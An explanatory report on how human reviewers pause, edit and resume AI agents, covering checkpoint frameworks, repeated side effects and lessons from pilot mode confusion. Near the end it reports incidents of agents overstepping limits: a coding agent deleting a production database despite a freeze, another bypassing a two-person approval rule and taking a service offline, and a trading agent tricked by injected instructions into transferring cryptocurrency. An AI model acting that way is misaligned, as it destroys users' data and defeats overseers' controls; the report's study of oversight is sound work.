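# Risks when human reviewers edit an AI agent's internal state before it resumes

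## How an AI agent is paused, edited and resumed

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to work through a task in many steps. The model receives text about the task and writes what to do next. Other software carries out that step, such as searching a website or running code, and returns the result to the model. Many agents can pause partway through a task. During the pause, a person can edit the agent's plan, notes or message history and then resume it. This lets people correct a mistake or change what they want done without losing the work so far.

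An edited entry can contradict other entries that the reviewer overlooked, and the agent may continue its task regardless. The reviewer may also have false assurance, the belief that an intervention has fixed a problem when it has not. Researchers have run few experiments on editing an agent in mid-task. Most of the evidence comes from related studies of language models by themselves, of people supervising agents, and of airline pilots, who have reprogrammed cockpit computers in flight since the 1980s.

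### What an agent's state contains

*Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model writes some reasoning and a request for a weather tool. The developer's program runs the tool, adds the result (88°F) to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which then writes its answer. An agent repeats these steps many times, and the conversation grows each time.

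Agents can also keep records that outlast a single task. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists the kinds that coding agents keep: facts about the software environment, a project's policies, what the developer wants, progress so far and past observations. These records are part of the agent state, which is everything stored that affects what the agent does next.

Take an agent that books flights for six people on a budget of 6,000 euros. It has bought two tickets at 700 euros each and has noted "4,600 left, at most 1,150 for each of the other four". A reviewer now pauses it, because the budget has dropped to 4,500. The state of such an agent might look like this, with one possible edit to each part:

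| Part of the state | What it might hold | A possible edit |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | The user's request: six flights, 6,000 euros | Change 6,000 to 4,500 |
| Reasoning text | "There is plenty left, so a direct flight is fine" | Delete the sentence |
| Plan | Buy four more tickets, then email the itineraries | Add a fare comparison before the next purchase |
| Memory | "4,600 left, at most 1,150 for each of the other four" | Rewrite the note with new amounts |
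| Tool results | The fares from the latest search | Remove a fare that has sold out |
| Workflow variables | Budget: 6,000. Tickets bought: 2 | Set the budget to 4,500 |

The reasoning text, also called the chain of thought, is what a language model writes before its answer or next action. Workflow variables are values that the surrounding software keeps for its own use, and the model may never see them.

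The budget appears in two rows of the table, and the note in memory is a derived entry, calculated from the old budget. With 1,400 euros spent, the new budget leaves 3,100 euros, or 775 euros per ticket.

Some agents keep their notes in a form that a person with access could edit by hand. The working memory in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) is a plain text document with three headings, "Goals and Plans", "Facts and Knowledge" and "Active Notes". The agent has tools to overwrite or patch the document and to add or delete lines. Other systems store state in several places. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, has one store for each conversation's state and another for long-term memory such as user preferences, according to its maker, LangChain. If a reviewer lowered the budget for this trip in the conversation's state, a "usual budget" saved in long-term memory would stay the same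 for the next trip.

### One cycle, from pause to resumption

In LangGraph, a developer lays out an agent as a graph of steps and can place an interrupt inside any step, for example before every ticket purchase. According to LangChain, when a run reaches an interrupt, LangGraph suspends the run, saves its state and waits indefinitely. The saved copy is called a checkpoint, and the run can later resume from it.

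The reviewer opens the saved state and changes the budget variable from 6,000 to 4,500. This is an edit in place, which changes a value already in the state, whereas a new message would only add to the state. LangChain notes that LangGraph saves the edit as a new checkpoint and keeps the original, so a developer can return to the original and start a fork, a new run from that point that leaves the old run intact.

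To resume the agent, the developer's program calls it again with the same thread ID, which LangGraph uses to label the checkpoints. LangGraph loads the state and restarts the interrupted step from the beginning, which can repeat actions the agent has already taken. The agent's code then builds a prompt from the state and sends it to the model. The edit can affect what the model writes only if the code includes the budget, now 4,500 instead of 6,000, in the prompt. If the code leaves it out, the edit may still affect a spending check in the surrounding software.

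CloudWeGo's *Eino* manual describes much the same cycle for a different framework. The developer sets the run to stop before or after chosen steps, and Eino saves a checkpoint. A developer-supplied function can modify the state as the run resumes.

All this works because a language model has no memory of its run apart from what the software stores and feeds back to it. Its training gave it general knowledge but no information about these six passengers. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide to the interface through which programs call Claude, tells developers to send the full conversation history with every request. It adds that developers can write Claude's earlier replies in that history themselves. The model has no separate copy of the conversation in which the budget is still 6,000. However, other text in the same prompt, such as the note about 1,150 a ticket, can reveal the old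 figure.

Anthropic is testing an exception in which its servers hold the conversation and each request carries only the new messages. The memory is still stored text, but it expires five minutes after the last request, and a human reviewer could easily take longer than that.

Since late summer 2026, some edits no longer work. Claude's reasoning reaches the developer as encrypted "thinking blocks", so a reviewer cannot rewrite it. On several recent Claude models, each block is also checked against the developer's standing instructions, the list of tools and every earlier message, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* guide. If any of those has changed, the request either fails or succeeds without the affected reasoning, depending on a setting. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts opened since August 31, 2026 on four other models. Anthropic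 introduced it because of distillation, the unauthorised use of one model's output, especially its reasoning, to train another, according to its *Preserved thinking* notice.

In the booking agent's conversation, the user's request comes before all of the reasoning, so changing 6,000 to 4,500 there makes every reasoning block unusable. Changing the budget variable does the same if the code copies it into the standing instructions. Losing the reasoning might help, because some of it concerned the old budget, but the agent also loses whatever it had worked out about routes and dates. Anthropic advises developers to add to a conversation rather than edit what is already there.

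### Four things that can disagree after an edit

Once the run resumes, four things need to be distinguished: the stored state, what the model infers from it, the outside world, and the reviewer's understanding of all three.

Suppose the reviewer has changed only the budget variable, which is now 4,500 euros. The model may still infer from the old note that it can spend 1,150 on each of the four remaining tickets, which would bring the trip to 6,000 euros, 1,500 over budget. The agent has also already bought two seats for 1,400 euros. These purchases are side effects, changes the agent has made outside its own state, and editing that state does not undo them. The reviewer sees 4,500 on the screen and may well assume that nothing else needs correcting.

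Stored records go out of date, and agents sometimes act on them anyway. Peng and colleagues examined 100 sessions in which real users worked with coding agents and found 40 likely cases of old information guiding an agent's actions despite evidence that it no longer applied. A model first picked out 60 candidates, and 40 remained after a check of the cited passages and their order. They also built 150 test cases in which an agent's stored records were wrong. In one example, an outdated record describes a branch of a software project as unprotected, and the agent tries to overwrite the branch's history by force, which the project forbids. The ordinary agent handled 38.7% of the cases correctly, compared with 93.3% when a system checked and repaired the relevant records before the agent acted. A reviewer who enters a wrong or outdated value leaves the agent with the same kind of record, although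 none of the errors in this study came from a reviewer's edit.

The facts an agent relies on can also change while it is paused. For example, a fare that was within budget on Monday may exceed it by Wednesday. LangChain tells developers to look up prices, stock and policies again after a long interruption, before the agent does anything that depends on them.

The gap between the stored text and the model's inference is harder to see. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) studied it in agents built on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The agents tidied files in a toy file system and were not allowed to touch locked ones. The researchers edited reasoning the model had already written, changing only the statements about whether a file was locked. The edit shifted the model's answer when they asked about the lock, but it changed whether the agent moved the file in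 only one of the paired cases. Replacing the complete reasoning with reasoning written for the opposite situation had a far larger effect. With the replacement, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, compared with none when it kept its own reasoning.

Mouseli and Moayedi think the action follows the conclusions and the plan in the reasoning, which the small edit had left unchanged. Correct information alone did not prevent errors either. When they gave Qwen3-8B an accurate table of every lock and had it act without reasoning first, 32 of its 101 attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. These are small models from a single developer in a very simple task, so the rates may not carry over to stronger agents. Still, a reviewer could correct the budget, ask the agent what the budget is, get the answer "4,500", and then see it buy the expensive ticket.

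Peng and colleagues call a record decision-critical if changing or removing it, with everything else held fixed, changes the action the agent proposes. If the booking agent takes its price limit from the note, the note is decision-critical, and the budget variable may not be.

### Flight management systems and modes

Airline pilots do a similar job with the flight management system. This aircraft computer holds the programmed route and targets, such as altitudes and speeds, and can steer the aircraft along them through the autopilot. Crews enter the route before departure and often have to change it in the air. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA, Sarter and Woods (1993) called it a core system of cockpit automation and studied how pilots dealt with it.

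Reviewers who edit a paused agent are like pilots who change a programmed route in flight. Both alter stored instructions in the middle of a task, and the machine continues from the altered version while conditions around it keep changing. Researchers have studied pilots' mistakes with such changes for over thirty years, although a flight computer, unlike a language model, applies fixed rules to what pilots type.

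Many of those mistakes involve modes. A mode is a setting that determines how a system behaves and interprets input. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) illustrates this with a universal remote control set to TV mode. Someone presses the power button to start the DVD player and turns off the television instead. This is a mode error, an action suited to one mode but taken while the system is in another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in a book on human error, attributes such errors to the combination of a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that interprets the same input differently depending on the mode.

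In a cockpit, the error can look much like a failed edit. An autopilot can follow the route in the flight management system or hold a compass heading. If a pilot enters a new route while the autopilot is holding a heading, the system stores the route but the aircraft stays on its heading. The autopilot can also change modes without anyone touching a control. On some Boeing aircraft, if a descent strays too far from its calculated path, the system stops following the path and holds a selected speed instead.

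Mode confusion is the broader problem of not understanding what the automation is doing. Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995), in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, traced it to three sources: mistaking which mode is active, failing to understand how that mode behaves, and failing to predict what the next mode change will do. They cited four airline accidents of the time that involved mode problems, all in highly automated aircraft. *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), acknowledges that training and design have improved since then, but still expects pilots to check that the aircraft is on the correct path and to step in if it is not. *Guidance Material for Mode Awareness and Energy State Management* (2023), from Thailand's aviation authority (CAAT), still warns of crews losing track of the active mode.

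Mode awareness, the opposite of mode confusion, means knowing which mode is active, what it will do and when it will change. Reading the mode's name off a display is not enough. According to a paper from an advisory committee to the FAA, the same is true of pilots calling out each mode aloud; it is more important that they understand the mode's consequences and anticipate the next one.

In agent software, the same edit can have different effects depending on the field. In LangGraph, a developer can attach a rule, called a reducer, to any field of the state to control how updates are applied, and LangChain notes that a person's edits pass through that rule like any other update. If a reviewer enters 4,500 where the current value is 6,000, a plain field will then hold 4,500, a field that keeps a running total will hold 10,500, and a list will hold both figures.

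## Stopping the agent where it can safely resume

Where an agent stops affects which corrections can still reach it and which actions it may repeat when it resumes. The evidence is about agent software itself and comes from manuals and developers' bug reports, not experiments.

### Stopping points

Strands Agents, another framework for building agents, can stop an agent after the model requests a tool but before the tool runs. It can also stop the agent after the tool returns its result, just before the next model call.

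A correction is easiest to make just before a model call. At that point, the saved conversation includes every tool result so far, and the model reads any change to it before choosing its next action. Editing the conversation does not undo actions the agent has already taken, such as buying a ticket.

A reviewer's correction can come too late if the agent pauses after the model has requested a tool but before the tool runs. Suppose the model has requested a ticket for 1,150 euros and the software pauses for approval. The reviewer lowers the budget to 4,500 and lets the agent continue, expecting it to find something cheaper. According to Strands Agents' *strands.interrupt* reference page, the framework stores the pending request so that it can run the tool without calling the model again. The agent therefore spends the 1,150 euros before the model receives the new budget. To prevent this,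 the reviewer has to cancel or change the request.

Eino's approval tool works similarly. CloudWeGo's *Eino Human-in-the-Loop Framework* guide includes a booking agent that pauses before it books a ticket to Beijing. The tool saves the destination, the passenger's name and the phone number, and shows them to the user. If the user types Y, the tool books the ticket with the saved details. If the user types N and gives a reason, the model receives the reason as the tool's result.

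Even after a reviewer edits a request, the agent may still act on the original. In a bug report to LangChain, the developer hopegood described editing a tool's parameters during a pause and then seeing the model call the tool again with the original ones. The booking agent could then buy one ticket at the corrected price and another at the old price.

Stopping partway through a step loses the most information. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers* guide, LangGraph saves a full checkpoint only when a step ends or, if steps are running in parallel, when all of them have ended. If one parallel step fails, LangGraph keeps the results of those that succeeded and does not run them again. Microsoft's Agent Framework also saves checkpoints after all parallel steps have finished. An agent stopped during a step may have paid for a ticket that no checkpoint records.

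In its fastest setting, LangGraph saves nothing until the run finishes, fails or pauses for a person. If the computer crashes after three completed steps, the record of all three is lost. A slower setting saves each checkpoint before the next step starts.

Someone watching the agent may also want to stop it from outside, at a moment the developer did not plan for. By default, Eino waits for running tasks to finish before stopping. The developer can set a time limit, after which Eino forces the stop and later runs the unfinished tasks again. LangGraph's "graceful shutdown" never cuts off a running step, according to LangChain's *Durable execution* guide. If a reviewer asks for a stop while the agent is paying for a ticket, the purchase will probably still go through. A step set to retry after errors continues until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

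### What happens on resumption

LangGraph, Eino and Strands differ in what they run again, how they apply an edit and what they leave out of a checkpoint:

| | LangGraph | Eino | Strands |
|---|---|---|---|
| What runs again | The interrupted step, from its beginning | The interrupted step, and any task cut off by a forced stop | The tool or approval code that paused, but not tools that had finished |
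| How an edit takes effect | It replaces a plain field, but a reducer may add it to the old value | A function written by the developer assigns the new value before the step runs | A new value replaces the old one in the agent's key-value store |
| What the checkpoint leaves out | Unfinished work within a step, and long-term memory | Options given with the original call, the layout of the graph, and private data fields | The conversation, which a separate session manager stores, and the agent's configuration |

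When LangGraph restarts the interrupted step, it runs the code above the pause command a second time, and the command then returns the reviewer's answer instead of pausing again. In a post on LangChain's forum, *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, Anthony reported duplicate log entries at every resumption. Anthony's team also had code that prepared work for a person to verify and was meant to run only once per pause.

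Anthony asked whether a step could detect that it was resuming, and was told that LangGraph had no supported way to do so. An internal flag exists, but it also switches on when LangGraph retries a failed step. Eino does let a tool check whether it was interrupted before and retrieve the arguments it saved.

Strands Agents repeats less, because it keeps the results of finished tools. However, Strands warns that code set to run after each batch of tools can run twice if one tool in the batch pauses for approval, once with the results so far and again after the agent resumes. If that code emails a receipt to the customer, the customer gets two.

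An edit may also add a message when the reviewer meant to replace one. LangGraph's standard message list replaces an old message only if the new one has the same ID, and otherwise adds the new one to the end, according to the tutorial site Agent Foundry. If a reviewer retypes the user's request with the new budget but without the old ID, the model receives two requests, one for 6,000 euros and one for 4,500. For fields that accumulate values, LangGraph has a type called Overwrite that makes the new value replace everything in the field, according to a guide on Mintlify, a documentation host.

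LangGraph also treats every edit as the output of some step in the graph, and the run continues with whatever comes after that step. LangGraph usually infers the step from the run's history, but developers can name one themselves. LangChain's *Use time travel* guide suggests naming a later step to skip the ones before it, which is useful in testing. In the booking agent, however, attributing a budget edit to the "approve purchase" step would send the run straight to the purchase without approval.

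The omissions in the table matter most if developers release a new version of the agent during the pause. CloudWeGo tells them to keep the graph exactly the same and to pass the original options again. Strands Agents' draft guide, *Checkpointing*, calls for the same tools, model and standing instructions, because the checkpoint does not contain them. A reviewer could read the whole saved state, find nothing wrong, and resume an agent whose instructions have changed.

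### How one ticket becomes two

Suppose a LangGraph developer has put the purchase and the pause in the same step. Before the step that buys the second ticket, the saved total is 700 euros. The step then does the following:

1. It pays the airline 700 euros.
2. It writes a note to memory that the agent has spent 1,400.
3. It pauses so that the reviewer can check the purchase.

The reviewer finds everything in order and resumes the run. The step starts again from the saved total of 700. It pays the airline another 700 euros, adds 700 to 700 and writes the same note as before. The agent has now spent 2,100 euros, but its state still shows a total of 1,400.

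This can happen even if the reviewer edits nothing, but an edit makes it more expensive. With the budget lowered to 4,500 euros, the state implies that 3,100 euros remain, or 775 for each of the other four passengers. Only 2,400 euros actually remain, or 600 each. If the agent spends 775 on each ticket, the trip will cost 5,200 euros, 700 over budget, even though every figure in the state will look consistent.

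Anthony's duplicate logs are one public report of a repeated step. Another forum post, *Twice execution of agent when using the interrupt*, describes an agent's main step running a second time after a pause. Neither report involves a duplicate payment, but the frameworks' own manuals describe the behavior that would cause one, so there is little doubt that it can happen. How often it happens in real use is unknown.

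The most direct remedy is to make the purchase safe to repeat. Programmers call an operation idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting the budget to 4,500 is idempotent, but buying a ticket normally is not. The agent can make the purchase idempotent by sending the airline an idempotency key, a label that identifies one intended purchase. If the airline's system receives the same key again, it returns the existing booking instead of making a new one.

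This works only if the airline supports such keys and the agent sends the same key both times. If the step generates the key at random, the second run will produce a different one. The developer can avoid this by generating the key in an earlier step or building it from fixed details such as the trip and the passenger. AWS advises developers to make every step idempotent before they add checkpoints, because recovery from a checkpoint can otherwise duplicate side effects or corrupt data.

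Another remedy is to record completed actions. In LangGraph, a developer can wrap the payment in a "task". LangGraph saves the task's result and, when the step runs again, returns that result instead of repeating the payment. Temporal's Strands Agents integration, which is still experimental, goes further and records every model call and tool call.

Such a record can fail without an error or warning. In *LangGraph HITL*, the developer anton found that tasks worked on a local machine but ran again after every pause on LangGraph's API server. anton traced this to the code for tasks, which looked for saved results only in storage that a developer supplies when building the graph, whereas the server supplies storage when a run begins. anton filed a bug report and suggested testing any agent that pauses by adding a log message above the pause, resuming the run and checking whether the message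 appears twice.

Even when LangGraph is recording results correctly, the task runs again if the program crashes after the airline has taken the money but before LangGraph has saved the result. LangChain therefore recommends combining tasks with idempotency keys or checks for existing results.

The developer can also have the agent pause only between steps. If one step buys the ticket and the next pauses for the reviewer, LangGraph saves the purchase before the pause begins. Only the pausing step runs again, so resuming doesn't buy a second ticket. anton and the reply to Anthony both recommend this arrangement. It is probably the best default for LangGraph, since it needs no help from the airline and does not rely on tasks. However, if someone starts a fork from a checkpoint before the purchase, LangGraph runs the purchase step again.

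### When the world changes during the pause

Running code again gives the agent fresh information, but the reviewer's approval was based on the old information. anton demonstrated this with a toy betting agent that compares two footballers' current scores, recommends one and asks for approval, all in a single step. Messi led by 4 to 2, and the user approved a bet on him. When the run resumed, the step fetched the scores again, and Ronaldo now led by 5 to 1. The agent used the user's earlier "yes" as approval for a bet on Ronaldo and recorded that bet. The scores were random numbers, but live fares would cause the same problem.

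Saving the request, as Eino's approval tool does, has the opposite weakness. The agent carries out exactly what the person approved, even if that action no longer makes sense. A reviewer might approve a 700-euro ticket on Monday and resume the run on Wednesday, when the fare has risen to 1,150 euros. Depending on how the booking tool works, the purchase could fail or go through at the higher price.

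A developer can combine the two by having the agent keep the approved request and look up the fare again just before paying. If the price or the flight has changed, the agent asks for a new approval.

LangChain gives similar advice for companies that handle approvals in a separate system. When someone resumes the run, the agent should take this only as a sign that the person has returned, then look up the approval in the other system and pause again if there isn't one yet. If the request has changed, it needs a new approval job. For example, if a manager approved a 1,150-euro ticket and a reviewer edited the request during the pause to a different ticket, the approval should not carry over.

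Some approvals last longer than the person who gave them may realise. In an example in the Strands manual, an agent asks for permission before deleting files, and the user can answer "y" for yes or "t" for trust. The agent's state stores a "t", and from then on the agent deletes files without asking, including files the user has never seen listed. If the booking agent worked this way, a "t" given under the 6,000-euro budget would still apply after the reviewer lowered the budget to 4,500, unless the reviewer also deleted the stored answer.

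In this example, the developer has chosen to store the answer. Strands also keeps approvals for its own use, but it leaves old ones out of the saved state because a restored agent would otherwise have what the Strands reference page calls "a standing approval".

Files can change during a pause too. If a coding agent read a file on Monday and a colleague rewrote it on Tuesday, the conversation still contains Monday's version. The agent should read the file again before changing it, or it may overwrite the colleague's work.

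The booking agent should reread the fares, the travel policy, any stored approvals and the airline's own list of bookings. The list of bookings is easy to forget because the state already records the number of tickets. After the repeated purchase, the state would show two tickets when the airline's list had three.

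## Finding out what the agent is doing before changing it

After pausing an agent, a reviewer needs to know what it was about to do, which stored instructions it is following and what it is allowed to do without asking. Otherwise, someone who lowers the booking agent's budget may be changing a number that the agent no longer uses. Most of the evidence about this problem comes from airline pilots. Two studies from 2026 covered people who use AI agents, but neither examined edits to a paused agent's state.

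### What pilots knew about their flight computers

Sarter and Woods first surveyed pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. Of the 887 pilots contacted, 135 replied. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% that the flight management system had modes and features they did not understand. Pilots who had trouble with the automation may have been more likely to reply, so these percentages could be lower across the whole airline.

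In one surprise the pilots described, air traffic control had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew did not change the cruising altitude in the computer. At the point where the display showed the descent starting, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots. When the crew started the descent themselves, the computer commanded an excessive descent rate of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its calculated path.

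In ten reports, pilots had lost track of which target was in force. Pilots enter some targets on a panel of knobs and buttons, where the numbers stay visible, and others through a keyboard, where the numbers can be on a page that nobody has open. A target on the panel can override one in the computer. For example, if a crew programs a descent but leaves the panel set to the cruising altitude, the aircraft does not descend.

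Sarter and Woods then tested 20 airline pilots in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerized cockpits. The other six were about to finish their training on it. Each pilot flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor acting as the second pilot and as air traffic control. The researchers planned tasks and failures around the problems from the survey. In quiet moments they also asked the pilot things such as which target the aircraft was following and what the mode display would show next.

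Routine reprogramming went well. Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty changing the route, entering a holding pattern, setting up an approach or adding altitude limits.

Pilots did much worse in unusual situations. During takeoff, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, pushes the throttles forward. Below 64 knots, it pushes them forward again if the pilot pulls them back. Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abort the takeoff at 40 knots. Sixteen of the 20 described pulling the throttles back, reversing the engines and braking, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When the researchers asked about it directly, three realized they had missed the step, and two suggested holding the throttles back by hand. One of the four who had included the step thought it was just standard procedure and did not know what it prevented.

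The pilots gave spoken answers, so the experiment does not show how many would have made the mistake in a real takeoff. Three of the 16 could explain afterwards what the autothrottle does during takeoff, so a lack of knowledge does not explain every mistake. Sarter and Woods call such knowledge inert, meaning that people can recite it but do not apply it when they need it.

The mistake most like a failed edit was entering new targets without engaging the mode that would use them. Five of the six pilots in training did this at least once, as did two of the 14 experienced pilots. In seven of the 11 cases, the pilot made every entry correctly but activated no mode. In the other four, the pilot started the maneuver in a simpler mode, entered the new targets in the computer and then forgot to switch to the mode that uses them. The pilots were surprised when the aircraft did not respond as expected.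 Sarter and Woods contrast this with a human colleague, who would understand that a new target is meant to be followed.

Experience seems to help with this mistake. If experience made no difference, a gap this large in the same direction would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. However, experienced pilots did clearly better on only three of the other tasks, not including the aborted takeoff.

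### Weak feedback and faulty mental models

Weak feedback is one of two causes Sarter and Woods give for these problems. The cockpit shows what the automation is doing, but pilots have to piece it together from several displays. In the simulator, the researchers cut the glideslope, a radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and its indicator disappeared from the display in front of the pilots. Some took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at that display.

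A missing symbol is easy to overlook, and missing information in an agent can be just as hard to notice. For example, if an edit causes Claude to lose some of its earlier reasoning but its reply looks normal, a reviewer has little reason to suspect that anything is missing.

The other cause is a faulty mental model, or wrong idea of how the system works. Once the aircraft had locked on to its approach path, the researchers asked the pilots how to leave approach mode. Seven didn't know any way to do it, and only three knew all three ways. Six wrongly thought that pressing the approach button again would work. A pilot told to turn away from another aircraft would have no time to find a way out of the mode by trial and error.

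The two causes reinforce each other. Pilots with a faulty idea of the system do not know which display to check, and poor displays make it harder for them to discover that the idea is wrong. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots also get fewer chances to discover such mistakes because the difficult situations are rare and they can avoid the functions they find confusing.

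Sarter and Woods suspect that pilots overestimate their understanding, because the problems in the simulator were worse than the survey had led them to expect. This comparison is weak evidence, since the survey and the simulator involved different groups of pilots. The experiment also had no comparison group with better displays or more training, so it cannot show how much displays and training each contributed to the problems. Still, it is good evidence that people can reprogram a machine competently without knowing what it will do in an unusual situation.

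### What accident and incident reports add

Two decades later, the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) described similar problems in a much larger collection of records. It combined the work of the FAA, manufacturers, airlines, a pilots' union and researchers. Sarter and Woods were both members of the working group, so the report's agreement with their earlier results is not fully independent.

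The group reviewed 734 incident reports from the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes voluntary reports from pilots and controllers, as well as 26 accidents and 20 major incidents from around the world. It also received summary data from trained observers who had sat in on 9,155 ordinary flights. About 60% of the incident reports included an error in using the flight management computer. Most were programming errors, such as entering the wrong runway or accidentally deleting part of a route.

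The figures for mode errors are less clear. According to the main text, mode selection errors were cited in 27% of the accidents, or about seven of the 26, but in an appendix the reviewers are said to have identified only two. The appendix lists two kinds of error, so it may be counting kinds instead of accidents. The report does not explain the difference, which makes the 27% a rough figure at best.

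According to the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, observers' notes showed that the way crews used modes contributed to more than 40% of poor or marginal ratings for using automation during climb and descent. Following the standard procedure of announcing and checking each mode did not fully protect crews from confusion. Those who avoided it had worked out in advance what each mode would make the aircraft do.

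Pilots get plenty of practice at reprogramming. According to the group, only one flight in ten is completed as the crew originally planned and entered it, mostly because controllers change the route, altitude or runway. The source of this figure is also uncertain, because one passage credits it to the observation data and another to a single airline.

None of these percentages is the chance of an error on a given flight. To calculate that, researchers would have to divide the number of flights on which crews made the error, including those where nothing bad happened, by the total number of flights. Incident files contain only what people chose to report. The working group also searched them with keywords related to automation, so the high share of automation errors is unsurprising.

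Local events can also affect the number of reports. Almost 60% of the incident reports involved an aircraft straying sideways from its route, and many of these came from a few months around the end of 2005. The group linked this peak to new computer-guided departure routes at Atlanta and Dallas/Fort Worth, which had caused many such deviations.

Accident reports have a similar limitation. Equipment malfunctions were a factor in 15% of the accidents, but the observers also recorded them on about 20% of ordinary flights. Without the second figure, malfunctions might look like an important cause, because nobody could tell whether they were unusually common in accidents.

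### Which agent settings work like modes

Degani and colleagues point out that a complex machine has many components, each of which can be in only one of its modes at a time. They therefore describe the machine's status as a vector, a list of every component's active mode. To predict what the machine will do, a person may need to know the whole list and how its entries interact.

Sarter and Woods describe such an interaction in an airliner crash at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft had a descent mode that let the engines go to idle and ignored programmed altitude limits. Pilots could select this mode deliberately or trigger it by choosing a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. In their account, the pilot did the latter, probably without expecting the entry to change the mode as well as the target. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact,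 too late to recover with the engines at idle.

Agents have settings that play a similar part. The following list is an analogy with cockpit modes, and products differ in which of these settings they have:

| Setting | What it changes | What a reviewer may get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Planning or acting | Whether the agent only searches and writes a plan, or also buys tickets | Approving a plan for later and starting the purchases at once |
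| Permission level | Which actions need a person's approval | Expecting a question before a purchase that the agent may make by itself |
| Active plan version | Which copy of the plan the agent follows | Correcting one copy while the run uses another |
| Summarized history | Whether the model receives the old messages or a summary of them | Editing a message that the model no longer receives |
| Helper agents | Who is doing part of the work, and from which instructions | Editing the main agent while a helper continues with the old budget |

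When a conversation becomes too long for the model, the software may replace older messages with a summary. The originals can remain on the reviewer's screen, but changing the budget from 6,000 to 4,500 in the user's first message may have no effect if the summary still gives the old figure. A helper agent is a second agent that takes on part of the task, such as searching for fares. It usually has its own conversation, and a change to the main agent's state does not automatically reach it.

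The number of combinations grows quickly as settings are added. If the booking agent has three permission levels and only two options for each of the other four settings, it can be in 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 states. Most of these are harmless, but some settings cause problems only in combination.

Suppose the agent is acting on the old plan, which allows up to 1,150 euros a ticket, and asks for approval only above 1,000 euros. The reviewer lowers the budget to 4,500 euros, which leaves 775 for each remaining ticket. The agent finds a fare of 950 euros and buys it without asking. The reviewer could have refused this purchase if the agent had needed approval for every ticket, and the agent would have looked for a cheaper fare if it had been following an updated plan.

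All three sources of mode confusion that Degani and colleagues describe could arise in this example. Even after reading the budget variable, the reviewer may not know that the old plan is active, may not understand that the agent can spend up to 1,000 euros without approval, or may not expect it to start buying as soon as it resumes.

Some of an agent's "modes" are only instructions to the model. In 2025, a company founder put a coding agent made by Replit under a freeze, telling it repeatedly to make no changes. The agent deleted the company's production database anyway. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of an agent ignoring a limit the user had set in advance. Before relying on a freeze, a reviewer should find out whether the software blocks the forbidden actions or the agent has only been told not to take them.

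### What users of agents fail to see

Wang and colleagues collected 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 overlapping kinds of failure. In 38 incidents, users could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do next. This resembles a lack of mode awareness in a cockpit. Half of the 38 involved agents that did much of the work on their own.

In one of these incidents, a user asked the agent Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. In another, an attacker got into the controls of a trading agent and tricked it into transferring about $106,200 in cryptocurrency. Nobody saw the instructions waiting in the agent's queue until the money had left the account. A reviewer who checked only completed actions would also have missed those instructions.

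Permissions can be just as hard to see. Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. They argue that what users can see, stop and undo depends on how an agent is deployed as well as on its model. The same model can therefore fail at the same task in different ways, depending on how it is deployed.

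The incidents show that people lose track of agents in these ways, but these counts don't measure how often either, because the databases contain only failures that became public. The search also missed some relevant records. When the researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had excluded, they found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that it missed more than 200 in all.

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) observed this confusion more closely by watching 31 people use one or both of two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. Most participants often used chatbots, but none had used an agent before. In one-hour video sessions, they thought aloud as they tried tasks such as planning a holiday or making slides.

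Some participants misunderstood who was supposed to act next, much as pilots can misread which mode a cockpit system is in. Operator asked users to "Take Over" so that they could sign in to Google Slides and then hand control back. At least one participant thought the agent wanted them to make the slides themselves and complained that it was "throwing the job back at me".

Fourteen of the 31 participants met at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator generally froze in these cases without showing an error message, so the main sign of trouble, as with the lost glideslope, was that something had stopped happening. Many users did not realize that anything had failed, and some blamed their computer or their own mistakes.

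A complete log is of limited use to a reviewer who cannot pick out the agent's current plan or its next action. Shome and colleagues found that both people who wanted progress updates and people who wanted only the final result had trouble reading the agents' logs, because important steps looked the same as minor ones. One participant wondered whether hiding the log would make the agent work faster.

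Participants still liked the agents, with average scores for each agent and task ranging from about 70 to 91 on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100. High scores don't show that users understood the agents. The participants were first-time users doing simple tasks, and regular users would probably learn what "Take Over" means. The study therefore cannot show how well an experienced reviewer would understand a paused agent.

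### Where the comparison with pilots holds

The most obvious difference is that pilots often reprogram the computer during a busy climb or descent, while the reviewer of a paused agent can usually take an hour to read its state. Because the agent's own state doesn't change during that time, the reviewer should make fewer mistakes of attention, such as failing to notice that an indicator has vanished.

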